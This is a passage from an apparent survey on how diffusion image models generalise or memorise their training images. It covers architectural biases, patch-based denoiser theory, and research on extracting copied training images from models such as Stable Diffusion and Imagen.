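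Both of their networks are convolutional, while many recent image generators are transformers. An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, found similar waves in a standard U-Net but none in a diffusion transformer that worked directly on pixels. A model can therefore generate good new images without geometry-adaptive waves. Wang and colleagues' finding that U-Nets and transformers generate similar faces from the same noise also suggests that the data play an important role.

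*Understanding Generalizability of Diffusion Models Requires Rethinking the Hidden Gaussian Structure* (2024) offers a competing explanation based on the data's covariance. It reports that denoisers become more nearly linear as models move from copying to generating new images. A linear denoiser built from the covariance of photographs would also use wave-like patterns, because the main directions of variation in natural images resemble waves. But it would use the same patterns for every picture, so it could not follow the outline of a particular face. The single-face test is also hard to explain by covariance. Copies of one face at different brightness vary in only one direction, so nothing in their covariance would make a denoiser keep any waves.

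A similar dispute concerns locality, the tendency of denoisers to compute each pixel mainly from nearby ones. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best linear denoiser is also local, and traces this to correlations between pixels in the training images. But this doesn't fully explain the results with scrambled faces. Scrambling moves the correlations without weakening them, so a network that only followed the data would have done as well on scrambled faces as on the originals.

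### Measuring the preference before training

A trained denoiser's preferences depend on both its architecture and its training data. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti, 2026) separates the two by computing an architecture's preferences from untrained networks. "Anisotropy" here means that a network learns some directions in the space of images better than others.

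The researchers first used very simple datasets, in which every image was the same 16 by 16 pixel pattern multiplied by a different random number from a bell curve. They trained a separate U-Net on 10,000 images of each pattern and measured how far its samples were from the true distribution. They trained hundreds of networks for each of five standard families of patterns, including single pixels and waves of every frequency. The U-Nets did worst on low-frequency patterns, where brightness changes slowly across the picture, and better on patterns confined to a small area.

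This does not contradict spectral bias, which concerns how quickly a network's output changes with its input, because frequency here means how quickly brightness changes across an image. Networks learn low-frequency patterns quickly in photographs because those patterns have large variance, but here all the patterns had the same variance.

Floros and colleagues explain the preference with a linear network whose last step is fixed and stretches some output directions more than others. With exact gradients, the network learns equally fast from data along every direction except the least stretched one, where it learns faster. Random batches make a larger difference, because they keep the weights fluctuating near the best solution with a variance proportional to the amount of stretching. The network therefore learns data most precisely when they lie along the directions it stretches least.

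To find these directions in real architectures, they took one million networks with random initial weights, gave each a blank image and a random noise level, and averaged the products of the output values:

G = E[s sᵀ]

where s is the network's output written as a column of d numbers. An eigenvector of G with a large eigenvalue is a pattern that untrained networks produce strongly. Floros and colleagues conjecture that a network learns best the data along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. They tested this by training networks on data along individual eigenvectors, and the results showed the predicted trend for both U-Nets and diffusion transformers.

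For the U-Nets, the eigenvectors were waves, and low frequencies had the largest eigenvalues, which matches the poor results on slowly varying patterns. When the researchers replaced the blank image with noisy versions of a photograph, the waves followed the shapes in it, much as Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw in trained networks. This is the most direct sign that the waves are built into the architecture, but G is not the Jacobian, so the resemblance to their result is only visual. The results also depend on details of the code. The U-Net's usual way of enlarging images, which repeats the nearest pixel, made its responses lopsided, and switching to another method changed the leading eigenvector.

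The transformers had no such waves, in agreement with An and colleagues. Floros and colleagues prove that a transformer's G has at most as many distinct eigenvalues as the image has patches. A 16 by 16 image cut into patches of 2 by 2 pixels has 64 patches, so its 256 directions share at most 64 eigenvalues. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, the limit is 16. The theory predicts no preference between directions with the same eigenvalue. Floros and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers have weaker built-in preferences than convolutional networks.

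They then asked whether real images lie along the directions that a U-Net learns well. Before training, they rotated the data in the space of images so that its largest variations fell on the U-Net's best directions. This rotation loses no information. The samples came closer to the true distribution for handwritten digits, faces and CIFAR-10. Without the rotation, a considerable fraction of the generated digit images contained no digit. With the rotation that the theory predicts is worst, the model generated too many 1s.

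This result seems to conflict with Kadkhodaie and colleagues' view that a U-Net's preferences suit photographs, since ordinary images turned out to lie in directions that the U-Net learns poorly. However, the two studies used different measures. Kadkhodaie and colleagues judged the denoising error and the look of the samples, while Floros and colleagues judged the distance between distributions, which they do not expect to track visual quality. A slight error in the overall brightness of every image could add a lot to that distance without making any single picture look wrong. The rotations are also related to the scrambled faces, because scrambling pixels is itself a rotation (possibly combined with a reflection) that loses no information. One such change made the U-Net much worse and another made it better, so changing how well the data match the architecture can either hurt or help.

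Floros and colleagues used small networks and 10,000 training images per dataset, and they make no claims about large commercial models. Their results concern fidelity, and they did not count copies of training images. They suggest only as future work that built-in preferences could help predict when a model will memorise.

It is still an open question how far these findings apply to large transformers. Marion and Wu left architecture out of their experiments because they consider controlled comparisons "delicate", and a U-Net and a transformer differ in many ways at once. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing three related transformers trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. One was small, one was large, and one was large with an extra training objective that improves image quality. Their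 denoising errors were almost indistinguishable, but the models that generated better images had larger top Jacobian eigenvalues. By the covariance formula, a larger eigenvalue means that more variety remains among the possible clean images.

Graikos and colleagues then changed the eigenvalues during training. Strengthening the network's response along its main directions improved samples, as did suppressing its response to random changes, and doing both helped more than either alone. The best denoisers in their experiments were therefore selective, as one would expect from Kadkhodaie and colleagues' shrinkage account, whether or not the patterns they kept were waves.

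## Do networks make new images by recombining small patches?

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, and each output pixel can depend only on a limited neighbourhood of the input. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best denoiser that obeys these two limits. It generates new images by combining small pieces of many training images, and it predicts, image by image, much of what trained convolutional networks generate.

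### Two limits on a convolutional network

A 3 by 3 filter makes each output pixel depend on its immediate neighbours, and each further layer widens the neighbourhood. The region of the input that can affect an output pixel is called its receptive field, and a denoiser with a limited receptive field is called local. Kamb and Ganguli trained one kind of network with a receptive field of at most 17 by 17 pixels on images of 32 by 32.

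A network that applies the same filters everywhere is translation equivariant, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Such a network cannot treat a pixel as part of an eye just because eyes usually appear in the upper half of a face photograph.

The empirical score satisfies neither limit. It weights each training image by its distance from the whole noisy image, so every output pixel depends on every input pixel. It also depends on position, because a training image shifted by one pixel is no longer in the training set. A network with these limits therefore cannot match the empirical score, however long it trains.

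### The best denoiser under each limit

Suppose that a denoiser may use only a patch Pⱼ of the noisy image to compute output pixel j. It must then give the same answer for every noisy image that agrees on that patch. The answer with the smallest squared error is again an average of the possible clean values, weighted by their probability given the patch:

x̂(y)[j] = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ[j], with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(−‖y[Pⱼ] − xᵢ[Pⱼ]‖²/2σ²)

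Here xᵢ[j] is pixel j of training image i, and y[Pⱼ] and xᵢ[Pⱼ] are the patches around that pixel. The distance now covers a patch instead of the whole image, so each pixel has its own weights. One pixel can move towards one training image while a distant pixel moves towards another. Hunt and colleagues' patch denoisers work the same way.

Requiring the denoiser to apply the same rule at every position changes the average in a different way. Its error is then a sum over positions, so the best rule averages over positions as well as training images. If the denoiser sees the whole image, this has the same effect as adding every shifted version of every training image to the training set. The sampler then returns a training image, possibly shifted, so its outputs are not original, even though 1,000 training images at 32 by 32 pixels give about a million possible outputs.

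| Limits | What each pixel averages over | What the sampler generates |
|---|---|---|
| None | whole training images | training images |
| Equal treatment | whole training images in all shifted positions | shifted training images |
| Local view | training patches from the same position | mosaics, with each patch in its original place |
| Both | training patches from every position | mosaics, with patches from anywhere |

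With both limits, CIFAR-10 supplies about 51 million patches for every pixel to compare itself with.

Real networks are usually not quite equivariant. Filters near the border need values from outside the image, and most networks fill in zeros there, so a patch with many zeros reveals where the edge is. Kamb and Ganguli adapted their formula so that a patch on an edge or in a corner matches only training patches that overlap the border in the same way.

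### Two training images, millions of mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example is a training set of one all-black and one all-white image. Write black as −1 and white as +1, and let each pixel depend on the 3 by 3 patch around it. If S is the sum of the nine noisy values, the squared distances to the black and white patches differ by 4S, and the denoised value of the central pixel is

tanh(S/σ²)

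This is the earlier formula for two single-pixel images, with the patch sum replacing the single value. For the empirical score, S is the sum over the whole picture, so every pixel gets the same value and the sample comes out all black or all white. Treating all positions equally makes no difference here, because shifting a single-colour image does not change it.

With the 3 by 3 view, each pixel has its own S. As the noise falls, tanh(S/σ²) approaches +1 where S is positive and −1 where it is negative, so every pixel ends up black or white. In the finished picture, each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. A single white pixel on black breaks this rule, because eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black. A white rectangle breaks it at the corners, where only four of the nine are white. Vertical stripes follow it as long as every stripe is at least two pixels wide.

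Two training images give about 4.9 million valid pictures from stripes alone, if the images are 32 pixels wide and their left and right edges join. Nearly all of these pictures are unlike either training image. Doubling the width roughly squares the number of pictures.

These images are also wrong, since the true distribution contains only plain ones. *Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization* (2023) describes a similar failure in a two-layer convolutional denoiser trained on images that were either mostly red or mostly blue. Standard diffusion did not keep the colour consistent across each image, but a different noising process did so with the same short-range network.

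During sampling, the average of a whole image reveals its colour long before a small patch does. At σ = 10, the average of 1,024 pixels has noise of only 10/32 ≈ 0.3, so it clearly separates −1 from +1. The average of nine pixels has noise of 10/3 ≈ 3.3, which hides the difference. By the time a small patch reveals a colour, distant patches may already be heading towards different colours. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* argues more generally that sampling passes through a narrow transition in which local denoisers necessarily fail, and locates this transition in experiments on handwritten digits.

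### Predicting individual images

Kamb and Ganguli tested their formulas on U-Nets and on ResNets, a simpler kind of convolutional network. They trained the networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and CelebA faces. None of the networks had attention layers, which let distant parts of an image affect each other directly. The formulas need no training, and the only thing Kamb and Ganguli took from the networks was the best patch size at each noise level, which was large at high noise and shrank to a few pixels as the noise fell.

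They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished images. They measured r², the share of the variation in the network's output that the formula accounts for. For the best-matching architecture on each dataset, the median r² was 0.94 to 0.96. Some of the paper's detailed results are somewhat lower, including 0.90 for both kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Matching individual images is still a much harder test than matching overall statistics, because two models with the same average brightness and variety can turn the same noise into different pictures.

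The best formula for faces depended on the network. ResNets matched the version with both limits, with a median r² of 0.96. U-Nets matched the version with only a local view, at about 0.90, and produced better-structured faces. A U-Net's receptive field covers the whole image, so it can use the borders to locate each pixel. This helps with faces because their features appear in similar places across photographs. When Kamb and Ganguli removed the border cue from networks trained on digits, by joining opposite edges of the image, the samples looked more like texture than digits.

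They also tried the formula on a publicly available U-Net with attention layers, which break the assumption that the network has only a local view. On 100 CIFAR-10 samples, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying formula. Some of the network's images were as incoherent as the predicted mosaics, and some were coherent but looked little like them. In the largest group, the network seemed to have turned a mosaic into a recognisable object, often by sharpening a foreground shape and smoothing the background.

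### Trousers with three legs

Image generators often draw hands with too many fingers or people with extra limbs. Kamb and Ganguli's networks made similar mistakes with clothing, such as trousers with three legs, shirts with three arms and shoes with two toes. When the formula started from the same noise as a network, it often made the same mistake in the same place.

The patch account also offers an explanation for extra limbs in generated images. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about five pixels wide. Parts of a picture further apart than this cannot affect each other within a step, so one part can turn into a trouser leg regardless of how many legs the picture already has. Each leg looks right within its own patch. This explanation applies most directly to convolutional networks. Attention can in principle connect distant parts of a picture, so extra fingers in images from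 models with attention need a further explanation.

### Copying at the scale of patches

Kamb and Ganguli prove that when sampling converges, each pixel of a patch mosaic has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch closest to the pixel's surroundings. Every pixel of the new image is therefore copied from the training set. Trained networks follow this rule only approximately.

Whether such a model memorises depends on the size of the regions compared. The one-third ratio test compares whole images, so it would normally count a mosaic as new. A test on 3 by 3 patches would find a near match almost everywhere, but this would be weak evidence of memorisation, since small patches of sky or skin look alike in most photographs. The partial copies that matter for copyright are larger than these patches but smaller than whole images.

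Under Hunt and colleagues' information threshold, identifying one of CIFAR-10's 51 million patches takes about 17.8 nats of information, compared with 10.8 for one of its 50,000 images. A noisy patch carries that much information only when the noise is low enough, so at higher noise levels the denoiser blends many candidate patches.

If a training image that supplied a patch of a generated image is removed, another can often supply a nearly identical patch. This would fit Dai and Gifford's finding that single training images matter little in large sets.

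### Other formulas built from patches

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, reached a similar explanation at about the same time, using a wider range of networks. They compared two U-Nets and two transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10, with the empirical score's denoiser. The networks' outputs were close to the denoiser's at low and high noise but far from them for σ between about 0.3 and 10, where the networks made similar errors.

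They then measured how strongly each output pixel of a U-Net responded to each input pixel. Half of the response came from a 3 by 3 patch at σ = 0.03 and from a 13 by 13 patch at σ = 30. Their formula uses patches shaped by these measurements, compares them only with training patches from the same position, and averages the results where patches overlap. Its samples had an average SSCD similarity of 0.55 to the networks' samples from the same noise, compared with 0.34 for the copying formula. But the samples from their formula had visible flaws, because errors made midway through sampling accumulated.

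Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, rebuilt the main formulas in one framework and compared them all with the same U-Net, which has attention layers. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 from 1,000 shared starting noises. One entry is a formula by Lukoianov and colleagues that sets each pixel's neighbourhood using the covariance of the training images.

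| Prediction | r² | Mean squared error × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying formula | −0.14 | 17.9 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, patches from the same position | 0.58 | 7.2 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, patches from any position | 0.66 | 6.1 |
| Niedoba and colleagues, 2024 | 0.67 | 4.2 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 4.3 |
| Linear denoiser | 0.72 | 5.5 |
| Best tuned patch formula, 2026 | 0.76 | 3.7 |
| A second trained U-Net | 0.93 | 1.5 |

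A linear denoiser uses no patches, yet it reaches a higher r² than any of the earlier patch formulas. Much of the r² must therefore reflect broad layout and colour, which the mean and covariance of the data determine. By squared error, the better patch formulas are closer to the network than the linear denoiser is, so they capture something it misses. The two trained networks match each other far more closely than any formula matches either.

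The best formula also depends more on neural networks than the others do, because Niedoba and colleagues tuned its neighbourhoods to imitate a trained U-Net and added images generated by that U-Net to the training patches.

They also tested the assumption of equal treatment by adding altered copies of the training images. At low noise, every kind of alteration, including shifts, brought the formula closer to the network. At higher noise, only mirrored and generated images helped consistently. They suggest that a small piece of texture is plausible anywhere in a picture, but moving a large piece often makes it look wrong.

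### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to convolutions, while Lukoianov and colleagues attribute it to the data. Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing the data while keeping the network the same, or the reverse. If convolutions alone were responsible, a network would use the same neighbourhoods whatever the images looked like.

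Kamb and Ganguli's measurements give one reason to doubt that this locality comes purely from the architecture. A network has the same filters at every noise level, yet the neighbourhood it uses shrinks as the noise falls. The best linear denoiser shows why the data could cause this. At high noise it keeps only the broad, high-variance patterns, so each output pixel depends on a wide area. At very low noise it keeps almost everything, so each output pixel is nearly a copy of the input pixel at the same place.

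On their project page, Lukoianov and colleagues show that a U-Net, a diffusion transformer and a linear denoiser used almost identical neighbourhoods when trained on the same images. The neighbourhoods changed with the dataset. For varied natural images they were compact and roughly round, and for aligned portraits they contained the outlines of faces. In the most direct test, the researchers added an artificial W-shaped correlation between pixels to the training images, and the trained model's response to its input became W-shaped. Nothing in a network's design favours that shape, so the data must have produced it.

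This shows that a network with a wide enough view learns from the data which pixels to use. The architecture can still matter, since a ResNet with a 17 by 17 receptive field could not follow a W wider than that. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' tests with scrambled faces and Floros and colleagues' tests with rotated data also point to an effect of the architecture.

Niedoba and colleagues (2024) suggest why a network would become local even though its training target depends on the whole image. At low noise, a small patch is enough to identify a training image, so the local and global answers match. At high noise, both are close to the average of the whole training set. Using only local patches therefore adds little error at most of the noise levels in training. During sampling, however, the noisy images are not noisy copies of training images, and the two answers differ. On these images, the patch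 averages matched the trained network better than the global answer did for σ below about 3.

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of a U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and sampled from the same noise.

| Change to the U-Net | Samples |
|---|---|
| Three shrinking stages (the default) | new, fairly realistic faces |
| Four shrinking stages | mostly copies |
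| Two shrinking stages | badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | blurred faces |
| Opposite edges joined | faces that ignore position |

Each extra shrinking stage widens the receptive field, so the changes in the first three rows track the size of the receptive field, as Kamb and Ganguli's theory would suggest. But the last two variants had the same receptive field as the default and gave very different samples. Levine and Weiss conclude that neither locality alone nor the statistics of the data alone can explain new images, and that a diffusion model succeeds only when its architecture suits the data. An extra stage normally adds parameters too, so the copies in the second row may be partly due to greater capacity. The results also come from one small dataset, and copying at that size depends heavily on how long training lasts.

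Another test used polynomial functions fitted to patches that shrank as the noise level fell, and the samples were poor. A local view is therefore not enough to produce good images, and the kind of function that a network fits to each patch also matters.

The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise attributes generalisation to both the functions a network can represent and the data statistics it learns. The evidence supports this. Correlations in the data largely determine which pixels a network with a wide view uses, and the architecture limits that view and affects how well the network uses it.

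Locality that comes from the data also cannot permanently prevent copying. The main correlations between pixels are much the same in 1,000 faces as in 100,000, but networks with wide receptive fields eventually copy the smaller set. Patch mosaics describe what these networks have learned before they start to memorise, which fits Hunt and colleagues' finding that their patch model matched networks best early in training. A network with a narrow receptive field, however, cannot represent the empirical score at high noise at any point in training.

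### Transformers

Attention in a diffusion transformer lets every part of the image draw on every other part, so the model must learn any preference for nearby parts. An and colleagues trained transformers that treat each pixel as a separate unit on 10, 1,000 and 100,000 images and examined their attention. With 10 images, most positions drew on the same set of inputs wherever they were in the picture. With 100,000, each position drew mainly on its neighbours.

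An and colleagues then restricted attention in the first six layers of a 12-layer transformer to local windows of 3 by 3 up to 13 by 13 pixels. This narrowed the gap between training and test error on all six datasets and at every training set size. With 10,000 training images, it also improved the FID, for example from 9.7 to 8.5 on CelebA in the smaller of their two models. With 100,000, the FID stayed about the same or got slightly worse. Placing the same windows in the last six layers worsened the CelebA FID to 18.1 with 10,000 images. Local attention therefore helps most when data are scarce and later layers can still combine distant parts of the image. The study did not count copied training images, so its evidence concerns overfitting and image quality.

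Larger models seem to tolerate similar restrictions. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still produced coherent images after the researchers replaced all its self-attention with attention in windows of 13 by 13 positions. But Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image and shrinks it further inside its U-Net, so at the coarsest stage each window covers most of the picture.

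Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, tested whether a transformer's neighbourhoods are fixed, as they are in all the patch formulas. They limited trained transformers to a chosen set of patches and measured how much the denoising error rose. At low noise, the error rose least when they chose patches using the attention weights for the particular image, which followed visible shapes in it. With 32 patches, this method clearly beat fixed rules based on distance, average response or covariance. At high noise, taking the nearest patches did as well or better.

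The useful patches were also largely the same for different networks. Patches selected by a transformer with 131 million parameters also helped one with 459 million, trained on the same images. Kang and colleagues explain that how much one patch reveals about another depends on the images rather than the network. This supports the idea that the choice of neighbourhood comes from the data, but the choice changes from picture to picture, which the fixed formulas cannot reproduce. Niedoba and colleagues describe neighbourhoods that adapt to the input as a natural next step for their 2026 framework.

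## When do diffusion models copy despite large training sets?

Researchers have recovered near-exact training images from image generators trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, although evidence from small datasets suggests that such models should not copy any of them. Their networks are too small to store every picture, and their developers stop training long before copying should begin. How easily a model copies an image depends on the size of the training set, but also on how often the image appears in it and how precisely a prompt identifies it.

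### Extracting training images

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues searched for copies in the output of Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model with 890 million parameters. They took the captions of the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in its training set and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all. Different starting noises normally give different pictures, so they flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical. They then compared the flagged images with the training set. In 94 cases the pixels closely matched, and checking by eye brought the total to 109 near-copies. That is about 0.03% of the captions, even though they had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies.

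The same approach recovered 23 of the 1,000 most repeated images from Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Nasr and colleagues attribute Imagen's higher rate to its larger network, smaller training set and longer training. Imagen's developers had not considered overfitting a problem.

They also trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and generated about a million images, which included copies of 1,280 different training images. Two published models trained on all 50,000 images produced 232 and 301 copies per million samples. At those rates, the 10,000 samples that Gu and colleagues used for each measurement would contain about two or three copies, so measuring a memorised fraction of zero doesn't rule out a low rate of copying.

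Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with 9,000 random captions from its training data instead of the most repeated ones. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to some training image. In several of them, only the background or one object was a copy. The search covered 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true rate is probably higher.

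Somepalli and colleagues found no significant copying in 100,000 samples from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. That model has about as many parameters as Stable Diffusion and a similar training routine, but it trained on about 1.3 million images, while Stable Diffusion's first stage of training used over two billion. Stable Diffusion copied more despite training on far more images, so the number of images alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers suspect a combination of text prompts, some images being repeated far more often than others, and enough training to overfit part of the data.

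### Repeated images

The training loss is an average over images, so an image that appears k times among n has a share of k/n, the same as a single image in a set of n/k. By the argument about learning speed, the sharp bump around a repeated image has an eigenvalue proportional to k/n, so the network learns it about k times sooner than an image that appears once. For example, it would learn an image that appears 50 times among 50,000 about as soon as one from a set of 1,000. As Somepalli and colleagues point out, repeating every image 1,000 times should give the same model as repeating none, if the number of training steps is the same.

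The measurements largely agree with this. Most of the images Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, although their search favoured repeated images. Somepalli and colleagues found training images that closely matched a generated image appeared in the set 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training image.

Repetition alone does not make copying likely. Nasr and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's training set at 160 million images. An image that appears 100 times in that set has the same share of the loss as a single image in a set of 1.6 million, whereas small networks memorise sets of only a few thousand. Most of the 350,000 heavily repeated images left no detectable copy. Removing duplicates therefore only partly prevents copying. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained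 again, the number of copied images fell from 1,280 to 986.

The reduction was greater for a larger model. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which describes Stable Diffusion 3, repeats the search with 350,000 captions and finds about a fifth as many potential copies when near-duplicates are removed from the training data. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) still filters this way, using SSCD to find near-duplicates and discarding about 20% of candidate images. According to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), whole-image copies are much rarer in newer models trained on filtered data.

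### Templates in newer models

Filtering works less well against partial copies. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", in which a model reproduces most of a training image but changes part of it. Webster found them in Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4, and notes that they persist in systems whose developers removed duplicates.

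Shop photographs are a likely source of copying. Somepalli and colleagues found that adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about 20% of the time. If a shop photographs hundreds of prints above one sofa, a duplicate filter may keep every photograph because the prints differ, so the sofa appears in the training data hundreds of times.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, tested 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already known to copy. Even without copying, a picture generated from a training image's caption resembles that image more than it resembles a random photograph. They therefore compared each image's similarity to its generated versions with the same measurement for 300 captions whose images the model does not copy. Allowing for 5% false discoveries, they classified 36 of the 61 images as typically copied, and about 46 when they looked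 for occasional copies. Only 2.1% of the generated images were pixel-level copies, and these reproduced five training images. Most of the others shared a layout with their training image.

Majhi and Bagchi found different amounts of copying in Stable Diffusion 2 depending on which images they compared. When they compared each of 164 candidate images with the images generated from its own caption, none met the test for copying, although 1,184 of the 1,576 generated images copied some candidate. When they compared the generated images with all the candidates that might share a template, 189 of 197 prompts met the test. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise finds more copying when it measures regions instead of whole images. These audits start from prompts or images that researchers already suspect, so they don't give the rate of copying in ordinary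 use.

### Labels that split the training set

Gu and colleagues found that labels can cause copying even when they contain no information about the images. They gave each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images a random label and trained a model that receives the label along with the noisy image. About 10% of samples were copies when all the images shared a single label, but more than 90% were copies when there were 1,000 different labels, or five images per label on average.

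A diffusion model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with its own label, produced copies in more than 65% of its samples after 12,000 epochs, whereas the same model trained without labels produced none. When each image was instead randomly assigned one of ten labels, the model copied about as often as it did with the true labels, so the number of labels mattered more than their meaning.

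The minimiser of the loss shows why. For a noisy image y with label c, the best denoiser averages only over the training images with that label:

x̂(y, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) xᵢ, summed over the images labelled c

The weights are the same as before, except that they sum to 1 within each label, so the training set is in effect split into many separate sets. If each image has its own label, the sum has one term and the denoiser returns that image whatever y is. This is probably easier to learn than the ordinary empirical denoiser, because the network only has to associate each label with an image and needs no narrow bumps around the noisy versions of each image. Each image still accounts for only 1/n of the loss, which fits with the long training that the effect required.

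Captions can act in the same way. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using either "a picture" as the caption for every image or captions that named each image's class.

| Training images | Copies with one caption | Copies with class captions |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22.0% | 46.9% |
| 800 | 7.3% | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 10.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.21% |

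Copying was two to four times as common with ten captions as with one. Web captions are far more varied, and some occur with a single image. But most captions share words with many others, so they divide a training set less cleanly than unique labels do.

Repeated images are also copied more when their captions repeat. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli and colleagues repeated training images either with the same caption or with a different caption each time. Varied captions consistently led to less copying, but moderately worsened FID when there were many repeats. When the caption repeats, the model learns to link it to one picture, and varying the captions weakens that link.

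### Images with little room to vary

Models of different kinds also tend to copy the same images. Nasr and colleagues recovered 361 CIFAR-10 images from a generative adversarial network. Of these, 244 were among the 1,280 that their diffusion models had copied, compared with about ten expected by chance.

In *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) propose a single explanation for why models copy simple images, repeated images and images with specific captions. They treat the images a model can generate as a surface. The local intrinsic dimension at an image is the number of independent directions in which the image can change without leaving the surface, and it can differ from one part of the surface to another.

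Ross and colleagues' idea applies most simply to the disk images of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, which vary in five ways and so have a true dimension of five. If a model reproduces one training disk and varies only its brightness, its dimension there is one, and all its outputs share that disk's position and size. If its dimension there is zero, it generates the same picture every time.

Ross and colleagues distinguish two causes of a low dimension. The model may have overfitted, so that its surface has fewer dimensions than the true one, or the true dimension may itself be low, in which case even a model that learned the distribution perfectly would copy. Repeated images are an example of the second cause. Independent draws from a smooth distribution almost never coincide, so exact duplicates imply that the distribution puts extra probability on a single point, where the dimension is zero.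 A caption can also lower the dimension by adding a constraint. A caption that fixes a disk's position and size leaves two of the five directions, and one that names a particular painting leaves almost none.

More data or a better architecture can reduce overfitting, but copying that comes from the data requires changing the data, such as by removing duplicates. Comparing training and test losses cannot detect this kind of copying, because the model has not overfitted.

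To test the account, Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 images from a published CIFAR-10 diffusion model, picked out likely copies and labelled them by hand. The copies generally had a lower estimated dimension than other samples. Training images that the model copied exactly also had a low dimension in the data, which suggests that the data caused the copying. Those it copied partially had an ordinary dimension, which suggests overfitting. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 86 training images that the model is known to copy had lower estimates than 4,251 others, even when the calculation did not use their captions.

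The estimates overlap, however, because an image with a plain background has a low dimension whether or not the model copies it. No available method estimates the true dimension for images as large as Stable Diffusion's, so Ross and colleagues could not tell which cause applied there. Their account describes models that already copy, and does not predict how much data or training leads to copying.

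### Bias before the test loss rises

The results on learning speed suggest stopping training early as the main safeguard, and Favero and colleagues argue that this can keep a model out of the memorisation phase. But developers usually use the average loss to decide when to stop, and a few repeated images barely affect it.

Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, found that a model can also drift towards its training set as a whole while the test loss is still falling. They trained 15 U-Nets on different sets of 1,024 greyscale CelebA faces, following the set-up of Bonnaire and colleagues. At successive points in training, they generated images from the same starting noise and measured how much the images differed between networks.

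The difference reached its minimum early and then grew. The test loss reached its minimum much later, and by then the networks generated clearly different faces from the same noise. Some of these faces closely resembled the nearest training face without reproducing it. On average, fewer than 0.1% of samples counted as copies under the one-third ratio test, so counting copies would not have revealed the problem.

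A denoiser can learn more about faces in general while its output comes to depend more on which faces it saw, because its error is the sum of squared bias and variance. Suppose training reduces the squared bias from 10 to 6 while the variance rises from 1 to 3. The total error falls from 11 to 9, so the test loss improves. But the expected squared difference between two networks trained on separate sets of faces is twice the variance, so it rises from 2 to 6.

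Garnier-Brun and colleagues traced this to the order of learning, using artificial sequences for which they could calculate the best denoiser exactly. Networks with different training sets learned the same coarse structure, then started to diverge when they began to learn finer structure, which they had to infer from fewer relevant examples. A simple score formula with no network or training also showed the bias, so the bias is not specific to neural networks or gradient descent. The group's 2025 workshop paper, *Early-stopping Too Late?*, had first described the effect, using the same kind of sequence.

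This seems to contradict Favero and colleagues, whose two face models generated nearly identical images up to τ_mem. But they placed τ_mem at the first clear gap between training and test loss, which can appear before the test loss starts to rise. Stopping at that gap is therefore a stricter rule than stopping at the lowest test loss, and it may avoid some or all of the bias. Comparing the two rules on the same networks would show whether it does.

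Stopping training at the lowest test loss is probably good enough for most uses, because the samples are new and near their best quality. Garnier-Brun and colleagues warn that it may not be enough when the training data are private, and Nasr and colleagues' results support this. As the FID of their CIFAR-10 models improved during training, Nasr and colleagues got better at telling from the loss whether a given image had been in the training set. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of training images they detected rose from 7% to nearly 100%.

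### Do rare images have to be memorised?

If better models leak more training data, memorisation might be part of why they are better. Nasr and colleagues raise this possibility, citing a theory that Vitaly Feldman developed for classifiers. In a training set of n images, many kinds of image may appear only once. A classifier cannot tell whether such an image is an outlier or the only example of a kind that makes up about 1/n of all images. Memorising an outlier does little harm, while memorising a representative example improves accuracy on its whole kind, so the best strategy is to memorise both. Nasr and colleagues recovered 3 of Imagen's 500 most unusual training images, and all 3 appeared only once in the training set. The same search for 10,000 unusual images in Stable Diffusion found none.

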